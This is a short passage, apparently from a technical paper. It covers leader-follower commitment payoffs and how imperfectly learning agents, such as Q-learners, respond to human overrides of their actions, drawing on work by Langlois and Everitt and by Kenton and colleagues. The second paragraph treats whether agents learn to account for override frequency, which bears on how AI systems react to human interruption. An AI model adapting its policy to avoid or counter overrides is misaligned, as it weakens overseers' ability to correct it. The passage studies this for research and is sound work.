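The effect is +8 if B always adapts and +1.7 if it adapts 30% of the time. It is positive as long as λ is above 1/9, so the operator can be fairly confident that the commitment helps. In the version where the follower can't see the action, the leader's open commitment to bottom needs a much higher λ to help. It changes the leader's payoff from 2 to 1 + 2λ, so it helps only if the follower adapts more than half the time.

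Imperfect learning also affects which arrows an experimenter finds. Langlois and Everitt showed that a Q-learning agent ignores the possibility that somebody will override its actions, so an experimenter who changed how often overrides happen would find no effect on its final policy. Kenton and colleagues draw an arrow from override frequency to policy because an agent that chose optimally would respond to the change. An operator predicting how an override will affect a team of Q-learners should leave that arrow out.
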